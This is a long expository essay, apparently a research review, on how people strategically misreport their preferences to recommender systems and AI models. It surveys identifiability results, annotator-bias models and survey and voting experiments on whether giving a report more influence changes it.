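Some users misreport to benefit strangers. Fedorova and colleagues were interested in campaigns where users like, share or comment on posts by creators they believe a platform is suppressing. In their survey, 32 of the 100 respondents had interacted or avoided interacting with content to affect other people's feeds. Most of the 20 who had interacted for this reason wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported. One had liked, shared and saved a stranger's fundraising video so more people would see it.

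These campaigns can work because recommender systems often predict one person's tastes from those of similar people. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the system keeps only the strongest patterns in everyone's ratings, so it can lose a small group's tastes entirely and recommend popular items that the group's members do not want. If enough majority users rate a niche item higher than they honestly would, the small group's pattern becomes strong enough for the system to keep.

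Fedorova and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this leaves nobody with worse recommendations and gives the niche item's fans what they want. The extra ratings have to be high enough to have an effect, but not so high that the system classifies the campaigners as fans. The platform can also benefit, since its recommendations improve and users engage more, even if the campaigners see themselves as protesting against it.

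They also simulated a campaign with reading histories from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained four versions of a small language model to recommend young-adult books, one on the real histories of 85,238 users and three on altered histories. In the altered histories, 80% of the users who had chosen a popular book also added a book by one of ten little-known authors. The model trained on real histories recommended the book by Allan Stratton, one of the ten, to only 2 of the 21 test users who had chosen it. The model trained on the least altered histories recommended it to all 21. Overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and the test included only 10 to 26 interested readers for each author.

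The campaigners may not be lying. Adding a book they will never read to their shelves misreports their taste, but it may also be a completely sincere request that the platform show the book to more people. The platform provides one button for both messages and treats every press as a statement of taste.

### Overstating to avoid temptation

The hardest cases to classify combine weak will with strategy. Suppose Mara now has the assistant to herself. She would like 80% long articles and a few clips, but she knows a few clips tend to turn into a whole evening of clips. So she tells the assistant she wants only long articles.

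She does not believe this and says it to change what the assistant shows her, so it is a strategic misreport. But she is trying to live up to a preference she sincerely holds, not to take advantage of anyone. If half of what she reads is still long articles, an honest report of 80% would have left a gap of 30 points, and the overstatement widens it to 50. A cross-check that treats bigger gaps as more suspicious would therefore penalize her for trying harder to resist.

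She has a further reason to overstate if the assistant averages her stated figure with her reading record, because the record pulls the average down just as her housemates did. If she honestly says she wants 80% long articles and her record shows 50%, her feed will have 65%. Reporting 100% would raise that only to 75%.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a closely related problem, in which people steer a feed by refusing to open some items. Each user has a deliberate side, which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive side, which decides how long the engagement lasts. The platform tries to maximize engagement. Tempting items hold everyone's attention longer, but some users get more lasting value from less tempting ones. In one of Shirali's examples, a person loves a singer but finds the songs too distracting for work.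 If this person plays the songs whenever they come up, the platform has no reason to offer calmer music.

The user can refuse the tempting item and so reveal what kind of user they are, but this means giving up something they would have enjoyed a little. Say a tempting item is worth 8 to them and a better one 10. Accepting brings 8 now and 8 at every later step. Refusing brings nothing now and 10 at every later step. Refusal is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead, and Shirali derives how far. When the platform would otherwise keep showing the tempting content, the user's planning horizon, in steps, has to exceed

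better value / (better value − tempting value),

which here is 10 / (10 − 8) = 5. If the tempting item were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed 10. People who look less far ahead accept the tempting items, and the platform goes on serving them.

Shirali then adds a button that is slightly annoying to press and does nothing except show disinterest. If pressing it lowers the user's utility by 1 and tempting items hold attention twice as long as better ones, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Users can now show what they want by pressing the button, so they no longer have to refuse every tempting item.

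In the model, a person whose impulses conflict with their interests can have good reason to send a platform a signal that does not match what they would enjoy at that moment. The model's users make no verbal reports, so it does not show that people exaggerate in words, and Shirali did not test it on real users. It also assumes that a person's deliberate side fully controls whether they engage, and that temptation affects only how long they engage. Someone who cannot resist opening the clips has a harder problem, and may find it easier to make an exaggerated request in the morning than to refuse clips all evening.

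### Which misreports harm other people?

Strategic misreporting need not be hostile, and a person's motive is a poor guide to whether they harm anyone. The harm depends on who else the learner's response affects. When Mara raises her report to 80% on the shared feed, the feed ends up 15 points from what each housemate wants, instead of 5. When she has the assistant to herself and asks for no clips, at worst she misses some she would have liked. The customer who claims to be giving up meat harms the shop, and may harm honest customers too if the discounts run out or the shop starts demanding proof.

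Even when a feed seems private, a false like can change what strangers see if the platform uses one person's likes to predict what similar people want. In the model of Haupt and colleagues, minority users harm one another by exaggerating, although each is only trying to get a better feed. The more they exaggerate, the more extreme their group looks, and the more likely the platform is to misclassify a member who behaves naturally. When the model has two groups, each member would do at least as well if the others in their group stopped exaggerating.

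Boosting a creator is meant to affect other people, and they may welcome it. But someone with many fake accounts can use the same method to promote things nobody wants. Fedorova and colleagues leave open how much damage such accounts could do.

Whether an exaggeration does harm can also depend on what everyone else has reported. Suppose Mara's housemates still want 35% but each report 20%. If Mara honestly reports 50%, the feed has 30% long articles, fewer than any of the three wants. If she reports 80%, it has 40%, the same as if all three had been honest.

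## Can words and deeds alone show which gaps are strategic?

Mara's assistant has two figures, 80% from her report and 50% from her reading history. It cannot tell from these alone whether she is exaggerating; it must also assume something about her. The difficulty already arises in interpreting behavior, even without a report.

### One record of behavior fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person in two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. A planner p turns those values into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person does in each situation:

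p(R) = π

Suppose a learner knows a person's policy (what they would do in every situation) and wants to find their reward function (what they value). Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner, meaning a way of turning values into actions, produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So even complete knowledge of what someone does rules out no set of values. For example, a daily smoker may love smoking and pursue it well, or hate smoking and pursue their goals very badly.

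Their poker example is less extreme. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, though he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two aims are exact opposites in this hand.

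A human observer could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but this works because the observer assumes she acts sensibly on what she knows. If a learner can assume that people choose optimally, watching them in enough different environments reveals their values, except for the scale used to measure them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method can fail when the learner doesn't know how rational the person is.

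Adapting an earlier theorem, they show that however the learner acts, it could do very badly. Under some reward function that it cannot rule out, its result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could produce under any reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. By that measure, three absurd explanations do about as well as any:

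- The person values nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action that scores highest at that moment.
- The person values avoiding exactly what they do, and always takes the action that scores lowest.

Any explanation that fits the behavior must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behavior. Each absurd explanation is only slightly longer than that program, at least in a programming language that can briefly express the basic steps it adds.

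A sensible explanation of someone's behavior also has an opposite that fits the behavior equally well. If Mara wants long articles and pursues them imperfectly, she would behave the same way if she disliked long articles and her planner aimed, just as imperfectly, for the opposite of what she wants. Reversing both the preference and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity hardly favors either explanation.

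One step of the argument is less secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complicated than the absurd ones. They point out that it has to specify how strong each bias is in the person whose behavior it explains. But human behavior is complicated too, and the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, its twin would be almost as short, and a learner that acted on the twin would give people the opposite of what they want.

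*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favor general relativity over the angels, and physicists would get the same predictions from either theory. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict identical behavior, but the choice between them matters much more because a learner may act very differently depending on which preferences it tries to satisfy.

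### Adding what people say

Asking people what they value adds no information beyond a full policy, because speaking is a kind of behavior and the policy already includes how a person would answer every question. *Normative assumptions*, another post that uses the planner and reward framework, adds that people sometimes lie or tell less than the full truth. A developer could train the learner on a database of known lies, but people would have to label them, so the learner would depend on the labelers' honesty and judgment.

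A simple model shows what a report adds and what it leaves open:

report = value + strategic distortion

behavior = value + lapse

The distortion is whatever Mara adds to her true figure in order to influence the feed. The lapse is the difference between what she reads and what she wants to read, and it is negative when she reads fewer long articles than she would like. Her two figures give 80 = value + distortion and 50 = value + lapse. Many combinations satisfy both equations:

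| Value | Distortion | Lapse | What Mara is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | −40 | Understating, perhaps to seem reasonable, and giving in to clips a lot |
| 80 | 0 | −30 | Reporting honestly and giving in to clips |
| 65 | +15 | −15 | Exaggerating a little and slipping a little |
| 50 | +30 | 0 | Exaggerating, and reading what she likes |
| 40 | +40 | +10 | Exaggerating more, and reading some long articles out of duty |

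The two equations have three unknowns. The learner can add any amount to Mara's value, subtract the same amount from both distortion and lapse, and fit her figures just as well. Her value could therefore lie outside the range from 50 to 80. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 30 = distortion − lapse, so the say-do gap measures only the difference between them. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because if Mara reports 80% and reads 50% every week for a year, the assistant has the same two equations 52 times.

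This illustrative model makes the problem look easier than it is. It assumes that Mara has one settled value, that her report and her reading measure it on the same scale, and that the errors are additive. It also treats every difference between her report and her value as strategic. If she might be sincerely wrong about what she wants, the first equation needs another term for her mistake, which leaves the assistant with four unknowns.

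### Data from many people

A platform has thousands of users, and statisticians can sometimes learn a lot from two flawed measurements of each one. They use Kotlarski's lemma, a result from 1967, which applies when each measurement is the sum of a shared hidden quantity and its own error. If the hidden quantity and the two errors are all independent, and one of the errors averages zero, then under some technical conditions statisticians can work out the distributions of all three from the measurements. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (Franguridi and Moon, 2025) states the lemma in the same form as Mara's equations.

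Independence is the main assumption needed to separate values from distortions and lapses. If distortions and lapses are unrelated to values and to each other, then reports and behavior vary together across users only because users' values differ. Suppose the reports have a variance of 225, the behavior has a variance of 169, and their covariance (a measure of how much they vary together) is 144. Then the variance is 144 for values, 225 − 144 = 81 for distortions and 169 − 144 = 25 for lapses. The standard deviations are 12 points for values, 9 for distortions and 5 for lapses.

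So the platform could learn how much its users differ in what they want, in how much they exaggerate and in how far they slip, but not the average of each. *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (Luo, 2026) describes the lemma as identifying the distributions only "up to location", so the whole distribution of values could sit higher or lower. If users report 80% on average and read 50%, they may be mostly honest but weak-willed, or mostly exaggerating and content with what they read. Assuming that one error averages zero would settle this, but it would mean assuming either that behavior matches values on average or that people report honestly on average.

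Independence is also doubtful. When Mara's feed is set by the average of three reports and both housemates report 35%, she gets what she wants by tripling her true figure and subtracting 70. If she wants 50%, she reports 80%, adding 30 points. If she wants 45%, she reports 65%, adding 20, so her distortion depends on her value. People who overstate to protect themselves from temptation add more when they expect to slip more, so their distortion depends on their lapse.

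The same limit appears in the data that developers use to train chatbots. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studies annotators who compare pairs of answers and may favor some feature, such as length, more than it deserves. Its model adds each annotator's bias to the quality of any answer that has the feature. Suppose one annotator's votes favor long answers by 1.0 in total and another's by 0.4. Those votes are equally likely whether length is worth nothing and the biases are 1.0 and 0.4, or length is worth 0.4 and the biases are 0.6 and zero.

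Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes can reveal how annotators' biases differ, as long as shared comparisons connect all the annotators. The data determine the biases "only up to a common offset", so no one can tell from the votes whether a feature makes answers better or every annotator overrates it equally. Somebody has to choose the offset, and Ferrara and colleagues call that choice "a normative decision".

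Their experiments show how much the results depend on that choice. In one, simulated annotators favored answers signed with certain names. The starting model used the different groups of names about equally, and standard training raised the favored groups' share to at least 96%. Their method removed 81% to 95% of that shift. The default offset keeps the starting model's rate, which suited this test because that model was already balanced. In another experiment, real annotators favored longer answers, and the method removed about half of the extra length that standard training produced. It is much harder to judge whether half was the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better.

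A platform that compares its users faces the same problem. It may find that Mara overstates her taste for serious reading by 20 points more than her neighbor does, but the comparison won't show whether her neighbor overstates it too.

### What would break the tie

Researchers can learn more by changing one term while the others stay fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers can potentially identify people's preferences if they can run experiments and see how behavior changes across environments. Suppose the assistant adds a short delay before each clip, and its designers know that the delay halves Mara's lapse. If she now reads 65% long articles, halving the lapse moved her by 15 points, so the full lapse was 30 points and she wants 80%. If she still reads 50%, she had no lapse and her report was exaggerated by 30 points. An experimenter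 could instead change the distortion by varying how much influence her report has.

The calculation depends on what the designers assume about the delay. The delay might annoy Mara so much that she reads more long articles than she wants, and the assistant would mistake her irritation for a value.

Some experiments also cannot separate a biased person from an unbiased one. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results, but may have a biased view of those results. If an option succeeds half the time and a biased user notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, the option seems to that user to succeed 70% of the time. The paper proves that this user's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 70% of the time. Classifiers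 given 10,000 simulated records of each type of user did no better than chance at telling them apart, even with 800 choices per record.

Biechy and colleagues then made one option fail repeatedly. Simulated users with confirmation bias, who discount evidence against what they already believe, kept choosing that option after unbiased users had given it up. About 16 forced failures separated the two groups well. But the same test can't distinguish unbiased users from users whose only bias is to overlook some successes, because both see a failure as a failure. An experiment helps only if the competing explanations predict different reactions to it. Biechy and colleagues also warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, and that real choices may reflect habits or strategic behavior, which their model leaves out.

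A different kind of observation can also help distinguish explanations that fit the same data equally well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model that estimates the average score for each chatbot answer and how widely scores spread around that average. Comparisons between answers cannot determine both on their own, but they can when combined with the probabilities that each answer clears a lower and a higher fixed standard.

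A third observation about Mara is useful only if the assistant knows something about its error. Her housemate's opinion of what she wants adds an equation but also an unknown, because the housemate may be mistaken or have a motive of their own. A message in which Mara tells a friend that she put down 80% to end up with 50% would be far more informative, since she has no obvious reason to mislead the friend. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the missing offset from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased, though someone would first have to establish that those annotators are unbiased.

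The remaining option is to assume something about people. A platform that trusts clicks over ratings in effect assumes that people never lapse, and one that takes all requests at face value assumes that people never distort them. Weaker assumptions can also help, such as one that *Normative assumptions* mentions, that people's stated regrets are accurate. If Mara says on Sunday that she regrets Saturday's clips, the assistant can count them as a lapse, provided she isn't saying so to influence the feed.

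### Which of these are facts?

Whether Mara believed the 80% figure she gave, and whether she gave it to shift the feed toward what she wanted, are questions of fact, though they may be hard to answer. A strategic misreport depends only on her beliefs and aims, so the assistant could in principle identify one without deciding what she truly values. If it found the message to her friend, it would know that she had exaggerated, even if she was wrong in believing that she wants 50%. How much a delay changes her reading is also a question of fact.

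Calling her evening of clips a lapse is partly a value judgment, because it gives less weight to what she chose at midnight than to what she thought best that morning. A learner can observe both, and which she later regrets, but it still needs a reason for giving one more weight.

*Normative assumptions* uses anchoring to show how such judgments enter. In anchoring, people offer more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number, and almost everyone calls this a bias. Buyers might also offer more because the seller paid them a compliment, or because the compliment and the sale will be broadcast to the world. The post treats the response to the broadcast as perfectly rational, and the response to a private compliment as somewhere between rational and biased. These verdicts depend on what we think ought to matter to a buyer, and people don't always agree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann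 cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and a study of the Allais paradox in which people disagreed about which choices were rational.

Looking inside someone's head would not remove the need for such judgments. *Learning human preferences* points out that even a complete diagram of how an agent works would not come with parts labeled "belief" or "preference". Whoever adds the labels has to assume something about what preferences are like, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs.

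### Would good odds be enough?

A practical objection is that learners do not need certainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that training on human feedback can produce useful systems even though the data only partly determine the underlying values. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. So perhaps the assistant should only estimate how likely Mara's gap is to be strategic.

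Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

odds of strategy after seeing the gap = odds before × (share of strategic reporters with such a gap ÷ share of sincere reporters with such a gap)

Suppose one user in five is strategic, so the odds that Mara is strategic start at 1 to 4. If 60% of strategic users and 30% of sincere users show a gap like hers, the ratio is 2 and the odds double to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. If both groups show it equally often, the odds don't move, however large or suspicious the gap looks. If 20% of strategic users and 40% of sincere users show it, perhaps because careful exaggerators keep their behavior in line with their reports, the odds fall to 1 to 8, so the gap is evidence that Mara is sincere.

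Sincere gaps are common, so the ratio often cannot be large. Feeds may differ from exercise, but suppose 35% of sincere users show a gap like Mara's, the same share as among the students who intended to exercise. Even if every strategic user shows one, the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9, which raises the probability of strategy from 20% to at most 42%. If the share is 82%, as among the older adults, the ratio is at most 1.2 and the probability rises to at most 23%.

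The assistant also has to estimate these shares, and it cannot count how many strategic users show a gap until it knows which users are strategic. More reports and reading histories will not help, because an honest Mara who slips by 30 points and a contented Mara who exaggerates by 30 would produce exactly the same figures. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, so the assistant's odds do not change. Estimating the shares requires cases in which the answer is already known. An experimenter could create some by assigning each participant a target, paying them according to how close a shared feed comes to it, and asking them what they want. That would show how often people exaggerate when they have a motive. The sincere share would need another source, because participants pursuing an assigned target have no temptations of their own to give in to.

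## Does the gap change when the report has more influence?

Misreporting to a learner is worthwhile only if it changes what the learner does. One test is therefore to vary how much influence a report has, keep everything else the same, and see whether the report changes. People who are steering the learner often have a reason to change their answer, while people who are describing what they believe do not.

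Suppose Mara's assistant stops averaging the household's reports and gives her a separate feed set entirely by hers. If she sincerely wants 80% long articles, she still reports 80%. If she wants 50% and reported 80% only to offset her housemates, she now reports 50%, because 80% would give her more long articles than she wants. Her reading history is the same in both cases, but the assistant can now use her new report to tell them apart.

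The strategic Mara exaggerates less as her influence grows. If her report has weight w and her housemates both report 35%, then

feed = w × her report + (1 − w) × 35

She gets the 50% she wants by reporting 35 + 15/w, where w is the weight of her report. That is 80% when her report counts for a third, 65% when it counts for half and 50% when it counts for everything. If it counted for only a tenth, she would need to report 185%, so she would settle for 100%. Her motive disappears only when her report has no weight. A learner that looked for gaps that widen with influence would therefore miss her misreporting.

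A report can also change because someone is guarding against temptation. If Mara wants 80% but asks her own assistant for 100% to keep clips away, she might still report 80% in an anonymous survey, which cannot change her feed. The test would correctly detect a strategic misreport, but she would be misreporting only to keep herself from giving in to temptation later that evening.

### An experiment with a music player

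Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their feedback when they think it will affect what a system recommends. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions on a music player the researchers had built, and could like, dislike, skip or restart each one. The player picked songs at random, regardless of this feedback. This avoided a problem with real platforms, where people who behave differently soon hear different songs, so it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to the music or to the algorithm.

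The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes, so these participants had no recommendations to gain. Before the second session, they also gave each participant one of three instructions. They told some that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others to how long they spent on each song. They told the rest nothing about the algorithm and asked them to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

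Both changes affected how participants behaved. According to the paper's summary, participants who thought likes and dislikes counted most used them 1.9 times as much as those who thought listening time did. (The averages in the results, 11.7 and 6.4 songs, give a ratio of 1.8.) The group that learned nothing fell about halfway between the two. Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and clicked on the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each song, presumably because they were sifting through songs to train the algorithm.

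Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, since telling people that an algorithm tracks likes sounds a little like asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that nobody had mentioned, and that people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions did not mention likes. The second reply is weaker, because people who took the instruction as a request to concentrate on listening time might well neglect the like button. Another result is consistent with strategic behavior. The prospect of recommendations led frequent users of music services to like or dislike 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for infrequent users, who probably had less to gain.

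It is harder to explain how the two changes combined. If people press "like" only to get better recommendations, learning that likes count should affect only those who expect recommendations. But Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction, so they could not show that the effect of the instructions differed between the half of the sample that expected recommendations and the half that did not. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference, though it should have detected an effect confined to one half. The instruction about likes raised the number of likes by 2.9 on average. If it had worked only on people expecting recommendations, the effect would have been about 5.8 in that half and zero in the other, a large difference compared with the standard errors of the average effects, which were about 0.7.

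Cen and colleagues call this surprising. They suggest that participants already believed, from using real music services, that likes are the best way to shape recommendations. That would explain why the incentive raised likes whatever the instructions said, but not why the instructions affected people who expected no recommendations. Some of them may have been acting out of habit, as Cen and colleagues also suggest, because they steer their own feeds every day. Others may have been trying to help the researchers learn what music they like by using whichever signal the researchers said they were reading.

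Helpfulness is a plausible explanation because the experiment measured how much feedback people gave, not whether it was true. Someone who likes 12 songs instead of 6 may honestly enjoy all 12. Participants made no verbal reports about their values during the sessions, and the researchers had no independent record of their tastes. Some described clear misreports afterwards, though. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. About 47% said they steer their feeds outside the study, but that figure is rough. Cen and colleagues classified the answers in ten separate ChatGPT sessions, and the share varied between them with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

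### When influence makes answers more honest

Economists who use surveys to value public goods have found that giving reports more influence can also make them more truthful. Respondents whose answers cannot affect anything they care about have no reason to lie, but little reason to think carefully about their answers. Carson and Groves argue that when answers do matter, whether honesty is in respondents' interest depends on the rule that turns answers into decisions.

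The rule most favorable to honesty is a yes-or-no vote on a single project. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, formally proved Carson and Groves's claim that nobody can gain by voting falsely under four conditions:

- The voter cares about the outcome.
- The authority can make voters pay if the project goes ahead.
- The vote concerns only that project.
- A yes vote never makes the project less likely.

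The proof compares a false vote with a truthful one. Switching from the truthful vote to the false one changes the voter's expected utility by

(chance of the project after a false vote − chance after a truthful vote) × (utility with the project − utility without it)

If the voter wants the project, the second bracket is positive. The false vote is then a no, which cannot raise the project's chances, so the first bracket is negative or zero. If the voter does not want the project, both signs reverse. The product is therefore negative or zero in both cases, however other people vote.

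For example, suppose a park is worth $40 to someone and would cost them $25, and their vote can raise its chances from 50% to 51%. A truthful yes is worth 1% of their $15 net gain, or 15 cents, and a false no gives that up. If their vote could raise the chances by ten points, a false no would cost them $1.50. More influence makes lying more costly and never makes it profitable, so if their answer changes as their influence grows, they may be thinking harder, but they aren't responding to a gain from lying.

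In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2013) used a field vote on a public good to test whether people always answer truthfully or only when it is in their interest. Their results fit the theory that honesty depends on incentives.

Vossler and colleagues ran a field experiment in Quebec with 220 participants. Each voted yes or no on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of C$10 to C$75. Three groups voted with real money, knowing they would have to pay if a proposal went ahead. Three plantings went ahead. Each of these groups had a different rule for turning votes into a decision, and one group did not learn its rule until after the vote. A fourth group took a survey and paid nothing, but like the others, they knew that the results would go to policymakers.

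The three paying groups placed statistically similar values on the trees, while the survey group gave higher ones. For a windbreak 600 meters long and three rows deep, the average was C$60 in the survey group and C$45 in the paying group with the most transparent rule. But the difference was no longer significant when the researchers kept only survey participants who thought the authorities would take their choices into account at least moderately. The exaggeration seems to have come mostly from people who thought they had little influence. This evidence is limited because only 30 of the 55 survey participants remained in that comparison, and a sample that small could easily fail to reveal a real difference.

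Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, compared a survey with a real referendum. In November 2010, voters in Middleborough, Massachusetts, decided whether to raise property taxes to pay for open space, recreation and the protection of the water supply. The researchers surveyed registered voters beforehand, when most did not know that a referendum was coming. They asked how people would vote and whether they expected the survey to influence policy. Slides from the project, *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, give these figures:

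| | Number of people | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% |
| All survey respondents | 478 | 50.7% |
| Respondents who expected some influence | 370 | 57.4% |
| Respondents who expected none | 91 | 25.6% |

The survey closely predicted the yes vote for the town as a whole but significantly underpredicted it in three of the six precincts. Those significant errors disappeared when the researchers kept only respondents who expected some influence, and the average error per precinct fell from about 6.0 points to 3.9. For the town's total, however, the full sample was slightly more accurate.

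People who expected little or no influence were too generous in the Quebec study and too negative in the Massachusetts one, so a learner cannot correct for low leverage by adjusting every report the same way. The Massachusetts result may also reflect who expects to be ignored, since people who distrust their local government may both oppose new taxes and doubt that officials will read a survey. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, point out that beliefs about influence are often entangled with the preferences being measured. To measure the effect of leverage, researchers have to assign it at random, as Cen and colleagues did, instead of asking people how much they think they have.

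Zawojska and Krawczyk tried a different way of rewarding honesty. They asked people the most they would pay in extra annual tax for solar panels in Warsaw's public spaces. For some respondents, they used choice-matching, which links the answer to the purchase of another good that is actually for sale. The method may replace a respondent's offer for that good with the offer of someone who gave a similar answer about the solar panels. If people who value the panels alike also value the other good alike, answering truthfully is in a respondent's interest, because it matches them with people whose offers resemble their own.

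People who answered under this method stated significantly higher amounts than people who had no incentive to be honest. So an incentive to be honest can widen the difference between reports rather than lower the stated amounts. But the higher amounts were not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows what the panels were really worth to the respondents.

### Strategic votes that look like bias

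When a vote has three or more options, people whose votes can affect the outcome can again gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a town will choose between a park, a parking lot and leaving the land as it is, and the option with the most votes wins. Someone who likes the park best and the parking lot least may vote to leave the land alone if the park seems certain to lose. Researchers who run surveys in this format often find that people choose the current situation more than expected, and they usually attribute this to status quo bias, an attachment to the way things are.

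*Public Resource Allocation, Strategic Behavior, and Status Quo Bias in Choice Experiments* describes an experiment designed to test that interpretation. The 270 student participants voted in groups of nine on 12 ballots, each offering two projects and the status quo. The researchers assigned every student a cash value for each feature of the projects, so they knew which option would pay that student most. Students knew their own values but not one another's. At the end, the researchers drew one ballot at random, and its winning option determined everyone's earnings.

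About 90% of all votes went to the option that paid the voter most. The students cast 1,031 votes for the status quo, which was the voter's best option in 954 cases and second-best in another 54. The researchers counted those 54 votes as strategic, which left only 23 that could reflect status quo bias.

Strategic votes can accumulate on the status quo even if no one is attached to it, because it appears on every ballot. Suppose a voter prefers the status quo to half of a large number of possible projects. If a ballot offers two of these at random, there is a 50% chance that one is better than the status quo and the other worse. The status quo is then the voter's second choice, so they would naturally vote for it if they had given up on their favorite.

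The 54 votes may not have been strategic, though. Careless voters would also pick their second-best option more often than their worst, since a terrible option is easier to rule out. The researchers argue that the second-best votes were strategic because 65% of them came on ballots that included one of the voter's three worst options out of nine. But three options drawn at random from nine would include at least one of the bottom three about 76% of the time. The ballots were not simple random draws, but 65% is not obviously high. The experiment also could not show that status quo bias is rare in ordinary life, because the students had no familiar situation to be attached to.

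Changing how much influence these votes have would be more informative. If the researchers told students that their favorite was in a close race with the status quo, strategic students would stop voting for the status quo as their second choice, while careless students would keep making mistakes. Some errors seem to persist even when accuracy is rewarded. *Are choice experiments reliable?* (2014) also used assigned values and found that participants did not reliably choose what paid them most, and that adding monetary incentives did little to help. This suggests confusion more than strategy.

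It can also be unclear why people's answers change over a series of questions. In *Strategic response to a sequence of discrete choice questions*, people's answers depended on the order in which they saw different costs. They may have been holding out for a cheaper version of the project, or they may have sincerely come to see a price as a bad deal after seeing a lower one. Answers to the first question in the series did not differ significantly from answers to a single yes-or-no vote, so it might be better for a learner to give first answers more weight.

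Vossler and colleagues suspect that complicated questions make it hard to work out a strategy. Only one of the 55 people in their survey group said thinking about how others might vote had affected their choices. Burton, in *Inducing Strategic Bias*, tested the idea by giving participants an incentive to bias their answers and changing the design of the task to see whether that would stop them. They could still find a strategy under most circumstances. The people in Quebec may have had less reason to look for one, since nobody had told them how policymakers would use their answers.

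### What else changes with influence

Sincere people also change their reports when those reports begin to matter. On a settings page that seems to do nothing, Mara might enter the first number that sounds right. If the page controls her whole feed, she may think more carefully, check what she read last week, and honestly lower her figure from 80% to 65%. A strategic Mara would also lower her figure when she got her own feed, so the direction of the change does not show whether she is sincere or strategic.

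Giving a report more influence also raises the stakes, which can change what people want. Mara may sincerely want 80% long articles in a shared feed because she enjoys discussing them with her housemates, but only 50% in a private feed. Giving her a separate feed would then change her preference as well as her leverage. Similarly, Zawojska and Krawczyk cite research suggesting that people who expect a survey to affect everyone's taxes may answer out of responsibility for others rather than according to their own preferences. Higher stakes can also prompt sincere people to speak when they previously had no reason to. This is one reason it is hard to interpret the surge in requests for religious exemptions when employers began to require vaccination.

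Self-deception can respond to a report's influence in much the same way as lying. If Mara has deceived herself, she has a reason to reconsider her inflated figure once it fills her feed with essays she does not want to read. Her reports will rise and fall with what she gains from them, even though she may believe every figure she gives.

When a report has little influence, people can also give an admirable answer with little risk of having to live with the result. Chen and Schonger, in *Social Preferences or Sacred Values?*, propose varying the chance that a decision takes effect to detect whether people care about the decision itself as well as its consequences. Someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to choose differently when that chance falls. But if Mara likes to think of herself as a serious reader, she may say 90% when her answer probably won't count and 80% when it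 will. The difference would come from protecting her self-image, not from trying to steer the feed.

### Which changes point to strategy

A change in someone's report is much better evidence of strategy if it follows the incentives the rule creates. The assistant could keep Mara's weight at one third and tell her when her housemates' requests really change. Suppose Mara wants 50% and reports strategically. If both housemates ask for 35%, she reports 80%. If both ask for 65%, she reports 20%, because (20 + 65 + 65) / 3 = 50. If she instead wants 80% and reports honestly, she reports 80% both times.

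More attention or a wish to look serious would not normally make someone swing from 80% to 20%. If Mara were trying to accommodate her housemates, she would move toward their requests, not away from them as a strategic Mara does. Even self-deception is unlikely, since she would have to change her view of her own tastes each time her housemates changed theirs.

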